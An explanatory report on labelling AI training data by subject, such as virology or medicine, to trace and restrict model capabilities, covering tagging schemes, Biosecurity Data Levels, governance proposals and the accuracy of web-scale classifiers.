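# Tagging AI training data by category to trace and restrict what models can do

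## What it means to tag training data, and what the tags are for

Tagging training data means labeling pieces of text by subject, such as virology, malware or nuclear physics, before a developer trains an AI model on them. The purpose is to link what goes into a model with what the model can do. A developer that knows which documents concern virology can test whether those documents gave the model its skill at virology. The developer can also withhold them from training, or confine their effect to a part of the model that the developer can switch off.

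Most of the interest is in dual-use knowledge, which has both beneficial and harmful uses. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* that the knowledge needed to manufacture vaccines overlaps with the knowledge needed to develop a biological weapon. They informally define a capability as the ability to perform a particular type of task. The target category is the kind of content whose influence on a model someone wants to trace or restrict.

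### How a model learns, and what it does not keep

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each position assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In training, the same text serves as input and expected output, and the measure of performance is how well the model predicts each token from the tokens before it, according to a U.S. Copyright Office definition quoted in HHR Art Law's *Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Version of Third Report on Generative AI* (2025).

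In practice that measure is a number, the loss. For a single token it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a text runs "hepatitis B" and then "virus". If the model gave "virus" a probability of 0.01, the loss is about 4.6; had it given 0.5, the loss would be about 0.7. The training program then works out, for every parameter, whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the loss, and shifts each one a little in the better direction:

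new parameters = old parameters − (step size × gradient of the loss)

The gradient is the list of those sensitivities, one for each parameter. The program repeats the step, usually on a batch of texts at a time, until it has gone through the whole collection.

The finished parameters are the starting values plus the sum of all the shifts made during training. Nobody can work out the separate contributions from that total, just as nobody can work out the deposits from a bank balance. Even a complete log of the shifts would not isolate one document's effect, because each shift depended on the parameter values at that moment, and so on all the text that came before. Removing one document would change every later shift. Scale makes the problem worse. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports training research models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, about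 eighty per parameter, and describes these models as not competitive with the best of their size.

Memorised text is a partial exception, because large models can reproduce some of their training text when given the right prompt. Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024) note in *Data-Centric AI Governance* that this happens most with duplicated passages and with outliers. They therefore warn that a developer can't count on a mass of ordinary text to dilute a small amount of harmful text. But recovering a passage from a model shows only that the model was trained on it, not which documents gave the model a skill.

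Training also happens in stages, and tags may have to cover all of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes the usual sequence. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict a broad mass of data over weeks or months. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset (radiology images, say), and reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Post-training increasingly uses synthetic data, which a model or program produces. The report also finds that recent gains in capability increasingly come from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use, so a developer that tags only its pretraining data leaves out a good part of what now makes models capable. What to tag is also less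 obvious in reinforcement learning, where much of the material is the model's own scored attempts at a task.

### One article, three levels of tag

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) quotes a passage from a web article about a hydroponic farm. The passage praises the farm for using little water, says that a sterile growing environment keeps out pathogens, mentions E. coli and salmonella on fresh vegetables, and then discusses the farm's energy use. Three research teams have published tagging schemes that would each treat this article differently. The schemes also target different categories (virology and some other subjects, biological threats, and medicine), so the comparison is only an illustration.

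A source tag applies to everything from one source. Roland and colleagues took their virology from Europe PMC, a repository of life-sciences literature, and their nuclear physics from the U.S. Department of Energy's research repository and the preprint server arXiv. They treated FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, as part of the general "core". The farm article comes from FineWeb-Edu, so under their scheme it counts as general text and nobody checks it further. Source tags take almost no work, because whoever assembles a collection already knows where each file came from. But they are imprecise, since a virology tag on a journal also covers its statistics and acknowledgements.

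Tagging documents requires examining their text. O'Brien and colleagues wanted to find what they call biothreat proxy knowledge, meaning biology that is harmless in itself but close enough to dangerous knowledge to stand in for it in experiments. They had a language model list key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. A program then searched every training document for the terms and kept those with fewer than two, about 92% of the pretraining documents. A classifier, a small model that sorts text into categories, scored the rest, and the pipeline removed those that scored above a threshold.

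"Pathogens" is one of the listed terms, so one more would send the farm article to the classifier, which would presumably let through a piece about vegetables. The stricter version of the pipeline has no classifier and removes the whole article if it contains two listed terms, including the material on water and energy.

Rathi and Radford tag individual tokens, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of separate features. Another model describes each feature in words, and they kept 600 features with medical descriptions. A token counts as medical if it activates at least two of those features far above their average level, and a neighbouring token also counts if it activates at least one. The second rule is meant to capture whole phrases, such as "insert the catheter", rather than just the last word. Because this procedure takes too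 much compute to run on a whole training corpus, they used it on a sample and trained a much smaller classifier to imitate the result. In the farm article, the words about foodborne illness are the likely candidates for a medical tag, and the rest could stay in training.

One reason for this effort is that a word such as "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security, and only the surrounding text shows which. Another is that models can learn from small fragments of text. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI trained on English documents, learned some basic French from occasional French phrases in them. Tagging each document as "English" would have been correct but would have missed the French.

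Several parties could attach such tags. *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) traces data through a supply chain of producers, aggregators, processors, developers, vendors and evaluators. Each knows different things about the data. A journal knows the subjects of its own articles best but doesn't know which models will train on them. An aggregator, which compiles collections such as FineWeb-Edu for others to use, can attach a source tag once for everyone downstream. Only the developer sees the final mixture, including licensed material and synthetic data that it generated itself. If the developer provides a sample, an outside auditor can tag it again and compare the results.

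### Tracing, restricting and checking

People want tags for three purposes, and a scheme that suits one may serve another badly.

Tracing means connecting an ability to the training data behind it. Gupta and colleagues suggest adding a ranked list of risky-information categories to a dataset's provenance card, the document that records where the data came from and how it changed. They would use the list as a first approximation of what a model trained on that dataset could retrieve or work out. Researchers can also start with something a trained model does and estimate how much particular training examples contributed to it. If the examples are tagged, researchers can then add up these estimates by category.

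Tags let a developer restrict what a model can do. The simplest method is data filtering, in which the developer removes the tagged data before training. Roland and colleagues instead use gradient routing, in which the tag on a batch of data determines which parts of the model that batch updates. Knowledge of virology goes largely into a separable module, which the developer can switch off for most users and leave on for a vaccine laboratory. Tags are also useful after training, because unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model, usually needs examples of what to remove. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) compare measures that act on data to what safety engineers call inherently safe design, which removes a hazard from a product instead of putting a guard around it. They add that the comparison holds only if the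 measures reliably reduce risk in practice.

Tags let an outsider check a developer's account of its training data. If a company says it removed material on biological weapons, a regulator with access to the tags and a sample of the text can see what the company counted as such material and how much of it remains.

Restriction and tracing conflict in practice. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much text, because for restriction, missing a harmful document is worse than losing a harmless one. Tracing with tags that broad would count text that doesn't belong in the category. A developer that deletes the tagged text after filtering it out of the training data also leaves an auditor with nothing to examine, unless it kept a log or a copy.

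### Labels that resemble hazard tags

Developers already label training data for copyright, privacy and quality, with much the same tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that curation can reduce copyright and privacy violations, remove examples of dangerous knowledge and improve provenance records. *Smart Data Portfolios* (2025) proposes a governance risk score for datasets that accounts for missing consent records, uncertain licences, the chance of re-identifying a person, and errors in existing labels.

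A dataset can do well by all of those criteria and still be hazardous. An openly licensed, well-written virology paper with no patient data raises no copyright or privacy problem and would improve most models, but it may be exactly what a hazard tag is meant to catch. A pirated romance novel raises a copyright problem but isn't hazardous.

Removing data also achieves different things for different categories. Copyright concerns particular works, and a model that never saw a work cannot have memorised it. This matters because the U.S. Copyright Office takes the view, according to Mondaq's *US Copyright Office Issues Part 3 Pre-Publication Report on Generative AI*, that a model's weights can themselves be infringing copies if they memorise protected works. Removal works similarly for privacy. Gupta and colleagues argue that a model is extremely unlikely to produce the link between a person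 and their social security number if it was never given that link.

Abilities are harder to remove because a model can combine sources. Gupta and colleagues call this derivation. In their example, a system works out how to build a toy rocket from two introductory textbooks, one on physics and one on chemistry, neither of which contains the instructions. Deleting a document that does contain them therefore doesn't guarantee that the model can't produce them, whereas deleting a leaked social security number comes close to guaranteeing that the model can't reveal it. Hausenloy and colleagues likewise distinguish controlling dangerous capabilities from older concerns about privacy and copyright, and accept that an ability may not trace back to specific examples.

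### The chain of claims

The case for tagging rests on five claims. Tracing depends on the first three, and restriction also depends on the fourth. People outside the company can't rely on either without the fifth. Evidence for one claim does little to support the others, so it matters which claims a study tests.

1. Someone can define the category. A category is a kind of text and a capability is a kind of task, and the boundaries of both are choices. Rathi and Radford count virology questions as medicine when they test their models; Roland and colleagues make virology a category of its own. O'Brien and colleagues measure biothreat knowledge with a multiple-choice test in which dual-use virology is one topic of six. The evidence here consists of written definitions and of how far experts agree when they apply them.

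2. People or programs can sort data into the category correctly. Labelling studies test this by measuring recall, the share of target documents that a classifier catches, and precision, the share of flagged documents that are truly targets. A classifier could score perfectly on both and be of no use, if the category turned out to have little to do with the ability.

3. The category predicts the ability. Gupta and colleagues offer an extreme case in its favour: a model of any size that had read only Shakespeare might never be able to reason about chemical weapons. Ordinary training data is nothing like that. Rathi and Radford say openly that their classifier finds text containing medical knowledge, which is a proxy for text that improves medical ability; some passages improve the ability without containing the knowledge, and some contain it without improving anything. Ziosi and colleagues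 list the relationship between the contents of training data and the capabilities that emerge as an unsolved problem. Attribution studies bear on it directly, and so do experiments in which an ability appears without data of the matching category.

4. Acting on the tag changes the ability. To test this, researchers train otherwise similar models with and without the tagged data, or with its effects confined to a module, and compare what the models can do. Ziosi and colleagues read the early evidence as favourable for complex subjects such as science and engineering and unfavourable for simpler tendencies such as toxicity. Even a successful result has a limit, since O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when a prompt or a search tool supplied it.

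5. An outsider can verify the result. Laboratory experiments say little about this, because the people who run them hold both the data and the model. The relevant evidence is what disclosure laws require, what developers publish and what access auditors get. An auditor who re-tags a sample of the data can confirm that the developer sorted it as described, but has to test the model itself to find out whether the ability is gone.

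## The proposals: who would tag what, and who would act on it

A developer that tags its own training data can decide what the tags mean and how to act on them, but a public rule has to specify what data gets tagged, who tags it, who may see the tags and what those people must then do. Two papers from 2024 suggested ways to do this for all kinds of AI training data, though they left much of the detail open. The most detailed scheme came later, from biosecurity researchers, and its restrictions apply only to data about viruses.

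### Risk rankings on a dataset's provenance card

Developers often build a training collection by merging datasets from many sources. Gupta and colleagues would apply their ranked list of categories of risky information to every dataset listed on the collection's provenance card, so that an evaluator could make a first estimate of a model's abilities before anyone tests it.

The quality of that estimate depends on whether the model retrieves information or derives it. A model retrieves information when it outputs something already in its data, which may be training text it memorised or material someone supplies during use, such as a company's internal database. It derives information when it works out something that wasn't in its data, as it would to get from two textbooks to the toy rocket. Gupta and colleagues also give a more harmful example, in which a coding model turns a description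 of a software vulnerability into a program that exploits it.

An evaluator can learn a fair amount from the card about retrieval from training data. If a dataset holds classified documents, for example, the model may repeat them. The card is much less useful for derivation, because each of the two textbooks would get a low rank and nothing on the card would show what a model could derive by combining them. The card also can't cover documents that users upload later. Derivation is harder to check after the fact too, because there's no test for an inference as simple as looking up whether a phone number is real. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they are drawing attention to derivation and have no measure of it.

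They also assume that no powerful model can reason without having memorised some data, and that dataset distillation, or shrinking the amount of data a model needs to learn a task, is still a long way off. If a model could learn a skill from a handful of examples, a category might matter even if the card showed almost no data in it.

The proposal also covers how to respond to a worrying result. Gupta and colleagues hypothesize that a model must reach a certain size before it can produce fluent output in a given field, and that beyond this size better data helps more than additional parameters. An evaluator would plot the model's performance at each task on a curve of fluency against correctness. The developer would then decide whether to shrink the model or remove part of its training data. Gupta and colleagues say the evaluation framework is still under development.

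Nobody has a duty to act on the card, though. Gupta and colleagues don't say who would maintain the list, who would rank the datasets, or how high a dataset would have to rank before a developer must act. They presented the paper as the first from a Frontier Data Initiative, with technical papers on benchmarking and auditing datasets to follow.

### Duties along the supply chain

Hausenloy and colleagues recommend five mechanisms that come closer to a set of rules, because they give most participants in the data supply chain something to do.

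One proposal is the canary token, a random string that an author embeds in a document containing dangerous information. The author registers the string with a regulator, which shares it confidentially with AI developers. The developers must search their training data for the string and remove any document that contains it. The tag is attached by the person who knows the content best, and developers can find it without a classifier. But authors would have to recognise that their work is dangerous and make the effort to register it, and anyone could make an untagged copy by leaving out the string. If the register leaked, it could also help people find dangerous documents.

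Under mandatory filtering, government safety agencies would set the criteria, developers would tag their data by running automated filters over it before training, and auditors would check that the filters work. Mandatory reporting would require developers above some threshold, and the vendors that sell them data, to disclose their pretraining and post-training datasets to a government auditor, including the sources, composition and filtering methods.

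The other two mechanisms control who can obtain data. Developers and vendors would have to protect datasets, and the programs that generate synthetic data, as carefully as developers protect model weights. Vendors would also have to verify their customers' identities, as banks do, and tell the government who asked for certain datasets.

Hausenloy and colleagues would introduce these measures in three phases. The first is canary tokens, which would let regulators see how much unauthorised training goes on. The second is reporting and customer checks, and the third, only "if necessary", is filtering and security rules. This order costs little at first and puts tracing before restriction, but models trained during the first two phases may already have learned from the material that the third would remove.

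The larger gap is in the criteria for unsafe content, which Hausenloy and colleagues leave to government agencies. They note that people disagree about what counts as unsafe. For instance, a developer might want to remove racist text, but a model may need to have seen some to recognise it. They would rather make developers disclose such choices than prescribe one definition. That's reasonable for racist text, where the disagreement is about values, but less helpful for virology, where a developer mostly needs an expert to say which data is dangerous.

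They also concede that developers could use synthetic data to get around the scheme. A developer can privately generate harmful text with a model that hasn't yet had safety training, without buying or collecting any data.

### Biosecurity Data Levels

The scheme that does define its categories grew out of a debate among biologists, and its main technical paper cites neither Gupta's work nor Hausenloy's. It followed a 2025 conference marking fifty years since the Asilomar meeting on the safety of genetic engineering. More than 100 researchers endorsed an appeal to prevent the use of AI for bioweapons development and other deliberate harm. In the *Science* article *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026) took up the appeal's call for controls on access to data. According to the article's abstract, the researchers endorsed only the earlier appeal,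 although Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* reported that they had endorsed the resulting framework.

Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues had already set out the details in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2025). They sort pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) by how much each type is likely to help an AI model acquire a dangerous ability. The names echo laboratory biosafety levels, but the two systems are otherwise unrelated. Their main concern is biological AI models, which learn from data such as genetic sequences and protein structures instead of text. When the developers of two such models left viral data out of training, the models did worse on tasks involving viruses. Bloomfield and colleagues take this as early support for their approach.

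| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Who gets access | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below; this covers the vast majority of biological data | Everyone | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes | Users of a managed-access system | Access logs, download limits, detection of unusual activity |
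| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range and environmental stability, in viruses from families that could cause pandemics in animals | Users with an accredited identity | As above, plus hardware keys and watermarks |
| BDL-3 | Transmissibility, virulence, immune evasion and resistance to medical countermeasures, in viruses from families likely to infect people | Users with approval for a particular use | As above, inside a trusted research environment |
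| BDL-4 | Enhancement of transmissibility, virulence or immune evasion beyond known natural strains, in viruses from families likely to cause human pandemics | Users who pass screening in advance | As above, with provenance recording and facial recognition |

Some of these safeguards are routine, but others, such as watermarks and decoy records, come closer to counter-espionage. A watermark would hide an identifier in the data so that officials could trace a leaked copy. In genetic data, for example, this could mean replacing bits of code with others that specify the same protein. Decoy records would describe biological impossibilities, such as a protein that couldn't fold, and opening one would set off an alert. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that watermarks are hard to preserve through editing or laboratory work, and that a badly designed decoy could end up in honest research.

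### How annotations change the level

Suppose a laboratory has a file containing only the genome sequences of many variants of a virus that infects people. The file is classified as BDL-1. A researcher elsewhere can get a copy through the managed-access system, which logs the request and limits how much anyone can download in a given period.

Now the laboratory adds a column that records how well each variant evades antibodies. This is a functional annotation, meaning that it links the genetic code to what the virus does. The sequences haven't changed, but a model could now learn which differences between them affect evasion, so the file moves to BDL-3. The outside researcher has to get approval for a particular use and can work on the data only inside a secure environment. If the virus comes from a family with pandemic potential, and the annotations concern variants with demonstrably enhanced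 traits, the file becomes BDL-4. Annotated sequences from a family that could cause pandemics only in animals would be BDL-2.

The jump from BDL-1 to BDL-3 reflects Bloomfield and colleagues' assumption that a model will struggle to predict transmissibility or virulence from genomes alone, because cells and organisms are complicated and noisy. On that view, laboratory measurements are the data worth guarding.

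They acknowledge that this may be wrong. Several models already predict viral fitness from sequences without functional data, and if large models can generalise well enough from sequences, the framework "would require revision". In Gupta's terms, a model would then be deriving what the annotations would have supplied. The scheme's rules cover only newly created data, and public archives already hold very large numbers of viral sequences. If those sequences are enough, restrictions on new annotations would achieve much less than the authors hope.

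### Trusted research environments

At the top two levels, researchers would use a trusted research environment instead of receiving a copy of the data. This is a secure computing facility that holds the data and runs approved researchers' code on it. Only results that pass a check can leave. Health researchers already analyse patient records this way through OpenSAFELY in England, and the National COVID Cohort Collaborative does something similar in the United States.

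Such facilities commonly follow the Five Safes: safe people, projects, data, settings and outputs. For pathogen data, these rules would work roughly as follows. The facility would classify its data by BDL and hold only what the project needs, preferably as derived features instead of raw sequences. Researchers and their institutions would sign an agreement on permitted uses. Their code would run on isolated machines with no inbound internet connection, and some facilities keep a public log of every job. Before anything left the facility, a reviewer would check it for dangerous sequences, laboratory protocols and advice on optimisation, as well as for the privacy breaches that health facilities already check for.

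Trained models are a difficult output to handle because they can memorise their training data, and the ability they have acquired may be what the restrictions are meant to contain. Bloomfield and colleagues would prohibit researchers from exporting the raw weights of models trained on high-hazard content. They also discuss safety evaluations that a researcher must complete before extracting a model, and safeguards that the developer must agree to. These conditions are presumably for less hazardous models, but they don't say where the line would fall, which would matter more than anything else in the rules to a laboratory that normally publishes its weights.

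Cost is another difficulty. The health examples show that researchers can do useful work without taking the data away, but none involves a large AI training run. A facility for pathogen models would need secure access to many specialised processors. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to fund a shared platform that small laboratories could use for a fee. The *Science* article, as quoted in Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026), urges governments to make sure that biosecurity rules don't exclude researchers from less wealthy institutions or nations.

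In return, Bloomfield and colleagues expect some other restrictions to become less necessary. At present, even if a developer leaves viral data out of an open-weight model's training, anyone can download the model and fine-tune it on viral data from the internet. If access to the most useful data for this fine-tuning were controlled, they argue, releasing the model would be less worrying.

### Who would assign the levels

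Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The board would write the classification rules and revisit them regularly. The scientist leading a project would classify the data before collecting any, ideally with a simple tool supplied by the board. An institutional or regional committee would review that decision within a guaranteed time, and the board would review the more worrying types of experiment. A scientist who disagreed could appeal to an independent body.

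Much of this design responds to complaints about the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most of the research it oversees. Its committees on access to human genetic data can take months to answer a request, and scientists have found some of their decisions arbitrary and nearly impossible to appeal. NIH biosafety rules apply only to institutions that accept its grants, but Bloomfield and colleagues want the new rules to cover privately funded work too. If Congress is slow, they would accept a first version from the NIH or a similar agency. They also say the framework can work in the long run only if every country with significant biological research adopts similar rules.

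They criticise older policies on dual-use research for asking scientists whether a dangerous result is "reasonably anticipated", a question people can answer in very different ways. Yet their own definitions of BDL-1 to BDL-4 use the same phrase. They recognise that the definitions need work and expect the board to turn them into lists of viral families, data types and quantities. Until it does, two laboratories could classify the same dataset differently, and both could justify their choice.

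### Would the levels have slowed the COVID-19 response?

*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post by a University of Virginia academic who admires the proposal, raises the most pointed objection to it. The post considers what would have happened if the levels had been in force at the start of 2020. Scientists openly shared the first genome of the new virus on January 10. Within weeks, groups around the world were studying how it binds to human cells, and Moderna and BioNTech were using such findings to choose vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of that functional research would probably have been BDL-3 or BDL-4.

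Bloomfield and colleagues anticipate the problem and say that policymakers should remove the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing "a significant and ongoing disease outbreak". The objection is that a panel of experts would have had to make that decision in January 2020, before anyone knew how significant the outbreak would be and possibly before the panel had ever met. The blog post calls this a challenge of implementation, not a criticism of the framework.

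The genome would have been a smaller problem than the post may suggest, because a plain sequence belongs in BDL-1. Vaccine developers could have obtained it through managed access, presumably with little delay. The binding and antibody studies would need an exception, and a workable one would have to take effect automatically, for instance when a health authority reports a new virus spreading between people. This would release some data on outbreaks that then died out. The release would also be permanent, since nobody can recall data from the internet once an outbreak ends.

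### Leaving control with the owners of data

Trask and Strahm, in *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI*, also want controls on training data, but for nearly the opposite reason. They think AI developers have too little data, because hospitals, banks and companies won't hand over records they can't control afterwards. They propose a standard called attribution-based control, which requires that data owners can control which of a model's predictions their data supports, and that users can control which sources contribute to the predictions they receive.

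The tag here records the source of the data, not a judgement about its subject. A hospital might allow its records to be used only for answering questions about diagnosis. It would earn money each time the records proved useful, much as musicians earn royalties.

Ordinary training mixes all the data together, so a developer would have to build the model differently to give data owners control. One option is a mixture of experts, in which separate sub-networks handle different inputs and each data owner can control its own sub-network. Another is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model looks up information in an outside database that the owner can disconnect. Encryption and secure hardware would let owners take part without exposing their records.

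A virology laboratory could use the same controls to restrict its data to verified vaccine researchers. But the laboratory would make that decision itself and would have a financial reason to grant access, and under attribution-based control nobody else has a veto. A regulator would still need something like the BDLs to decide which owners may not open their data to everyone. And although disconnecting a source stops the model from retrieving its contents, the model may still infer them from other sources.

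Trask and Strahm describe attribution-based control as "an achievable present reality" because its components work separately, but that does not show that they work together as a complete system. Their recommendations also suggest that this work remains to be done, since they want DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to assemble the components and test a proof of concept. The National Science Foundation would then subsidise early adopters, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology would lead work on international standards.

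### Endorsements, official action and rival schemes

Pannu, a physician at Johns Hopkins University who co-wrote both BDL papers, has taken the idea to Congress. In *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*, Pannu (2025) asked a House subcommittee to have the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy draw up a formal framework for biological data controls. Such controls already had some support. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology had endorsed targeted security controls on data prone to misuse, and Congress was considering a bill, based on the commission's advice, for a "Web of Biological Data" with tiers of access. Neither the commission's position nor the bill amounts to an endorsement of the five levels. Pannu also noted that no government-backed expert panel had yet told developers which data to worry about, although some developers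 were already leaving out data on viruses and toxins.

The National Academies had recommended a looser approach. Their report advised the government to watch for new datasets that could create risks and to record the provenance of biological data, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity*. It also found that no available AI tool could design a new virus and that no known dataset could train one to do so. That assessment soon became outdated. In December 2025, Pannu told the subcommittee that researchers had synthesised viable AI-generated genomes of bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria.

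In July 2026 the White House chose to restrict experiments through federal funding. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for research that makes biological agents more dangerous and for certain research abroad, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). Because the policy works through funding, it has little effect on laboratories that take no federal money, the same weakness that Bloomfield and colleagues identified in the NIH's rules.

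A Pathogen Data Board with authority over everyone would depart from American practice. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* describes laboratory oversight as a mix of federal law, federal guidance and self-governance. It's unclear who in the White House would do the work Pannu asked for. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that specialised biosecurity staff there had dwindled, and three former officials said that at times nobody had worked solely on the subject.

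A memo from EBRC (2026), an American consortium for engineering biology, proposes managed access to biological data across the federal government's many repositories. It warns that someone could combine individually low-risk records to reconstruct characteristics of a pathogen that no single repository reveals. Any scheme that classifies datasets one at a time, including the BDLs, has this problem. The monitoring proposed by Bloomfield and colleagues would partly address it by looking for users who request unusual combinations of datasets.

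NTI|bio, a biosecurity organisation, would classify the tools instead of the data. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), by the same University of Virginia academic, describes NTI|bio's framework. A tool that predicts how proteins interact would be very low risk. A model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with functional data would be high risk, and its users would have to document their projects and have institutional oversight. A tool's risk level depends partly on its training data, so a developer would probably need something like a BDL tag to determine it. The academic likes both schemes but doubts that university laboratories will adopt managed access to their tools, because promotion committees reward people for releasing code and weights openly.

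Large AI companies also control access to finished models. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind vet users who want advanced capabilities and monitor accounts for suspicious behaviour. It also quotes Jason Hausenloy, by then policy lead at the Center for AI Safety, who considered a serious incident involving AI and biology possible within a year.

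All of these schemes assume that the people they are meant to stop need someone else's data or model. An August 2026 RAND report, summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, finds that this may be true of individuals with few resources. Access controls might not stop states and other well-resourced groups, and the report recommends deterrence for them.

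## How accurately categories can be assigned to web-scale data

A laboratory can classify its own dataset by hand, as Bloomfield and colleagues want it to, but the billions of web pages that go into a language model are too many to label this way. Developers usually write a taxonomy, which is a list of categories with definitions, and have experts or a large language model apply it to a sample of pages. They then train a much smaller classifier to imitate those labels and run it over the whole collection.

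### From a taxonomy to billions of labels

In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) built WebOrganizer, which assigns each page one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats, such as news article or tutorial. They drafted the category definitions after looking at existing web directories, had a large model (Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters) label sample pages with them, and revised them after reviewing the labels. They made some revisions mainly to suit the model, such as merging comment sections with discussion forums because it had trouble telling them apart.

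They also wrote rules for awkward cases, which place medicine under "Health", biology under "Science & Technology", and health insurance under "Finance & Business". A virology paper could reasonably go under either of the first two, and both categories are far too broad to serve as a hazard tag.

The large model then labelled 100,000 pages. For each page, it received the text, the web address, the category definitions in random order and five worked examples of difficult choices. A cheaper model labelled a million pages. Wettig and colleagues trained a 140-million-parameter classifier on the cheaper model's labels, then on 80,000 of the large model's labels, and ran it over 200 billion tokens of web text.

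The classifier matched the large model on 93.5% of topics and 91.8% of formats. In the worst category, the figures were 87.1% for topics and 80.5% for formats. But Wettig and colleagues counted only pages on which the large model was at least 75% confident. This excluded 14% of pages for topics and 21% for formats, presumably including many of the borderline ones. If the classifier matched the large model on half of the excluded pages, overall agreement on topics would be about 87%. The large model's own labels weren't fully consistent either, since about 2% of its topic labels changed when Wettig and colleagues reshuffled the categories and examples, even on the confident pages.

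*Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), from the company Essential AI, describes a much larger collection of 23.6 billion documents, or 24 trillion tokens, with labels in twelve categories covering subject, type of page, difficulty and quality. The subject labels follow a public-domain analogue of the Dewey Decimal System that libraries use, so 5 is science, 51 is mathematics and 512 is algebra. A document that fits two subjects can have two subject labels.

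Essential AI had a 32-billion-parameter model label about 105 million documents, then trained a half-billion-parameter model on a sample of the results. The small model was fifty times faster because of its size, and because it needed no instructions and answered in about 51 tokens instead of 791. Labelling the whole collection still took about 90,000 processor-hours, or roughly a week on 512 AMD chips.

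### How much the labellers agree

Essential AI checked its labels against those of two commercial models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using a variant of Cohen's kappa. This statistic measures how far two labellers agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one answer is very common. Two labellers who each call 90% of documents harmless at random would agree 82% of the time. If two real labellers also each call 90% of documents harmless, and they agree 90% of the time, κ is only 0.44.

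On about 2,000 random documents, the small classifier reached a κ of 0.88 for the broadest level of subject, 0.81 for the next and 0.63 for the narrowest. That decline matters for hazard tagging because a subject like virology would probably fall at the narrowest level or below it. The classifier reached a κ of only 0.27 for detecting errors introduced when a program extracted the text from a web page.

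Systems from 2026 attach more labels to each text. For *propella-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) wrote an 8,000-word manual for labelling 18 properties of a document and released more than three billion sets of labels. Their best model scored 0.779 on a combined measure of agreement with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Labelling a million documents takes about 10.3 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, so a collection the size of Essential AI's would take around 243,000 hours.

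*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) goes further, with 33,732 concepts arranged under the Library of Congress classification. A language model tested the labels by judging 4.93 million concepts that the paper's annotator had assigned to unseen passages. This check can find wrongly assigned concepts but not those the annotator missed, and misses are the worse errors for anyone trying to keep dangerous text out of a model.

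All of these tests use one model to grade another. Idahl and colleagues warn that their classifier and the model they checked it against may share biases, in which case high agreement could hide mistakes that both models make.

Comparisons between model and human labels use much smaller samples. In *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026), a study of web traffic, one author classified 100 websites without seeing the model's labels. Agreement between the author and the model was respectable, with a κ of 0.76 on one classification and 0.82 on the other. But the sample contained only one academic-research site, so it provides almost no evidence of how well the model recognises such sites.

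### What happens when the category is rare

Hazardous material is presumably a tiny part of the web, which makes even a good classifier's output hard to use. Suppose a developer has one billion documents, of which one million (0.1%) belong to the target category. A classifier with 95% recall and a 2% false-positive rate would catch 950,000 of these and miss 50,000. It would also wrongly flag 2% of the other 999 million documents, or 19.98 million.

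precision = 950,000 / (950,000 + 19,980,000) ≈ 4.5%

About 21 out of every 22 flagged documents don't belong in the category. The developer would have to cut the false-positive rate to below 0.1% to reach even 50% precision.

It could add another classifier with the same error rates. The table shows what happens if the two make their errors independently.

| Rule for flagging a document | Targets caught | Targets missed | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
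|---|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier flags it | 950,000 | 50,000 | 19.98 million | 4.5% |
| Both classifiers flag it | 902,500 | 97,500 | 399,600 | 69% |
| Either classifier flags it | 997,500 | 2,500 | 39.56 million | 2.5% |

Flagging a document only when both verdicts agree greatly reduces the share of flagged documents that are mistakes, but nearly doubles the number of documents missed. Accepting either verdict misses very few documents but wrongly flags almost 4% of the collection.

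It is optimistic to assume that the classifiers' errors are independent. Developers often train classifiers on labels from the same large model, and documents that are hard for one classifier tend to be hard for another. If the word "hepatitis" in a hospital leaflet causes an error in one classifier, it will probably cause an error in the next. If the added classifier repeats half of the original false alarms instead of 2%, nearly ten million remain, and precision is about 8% instead of 69%. Misses overlap in the same way, so flagging a document when either classifier does would also miss more than 2,500 targets.

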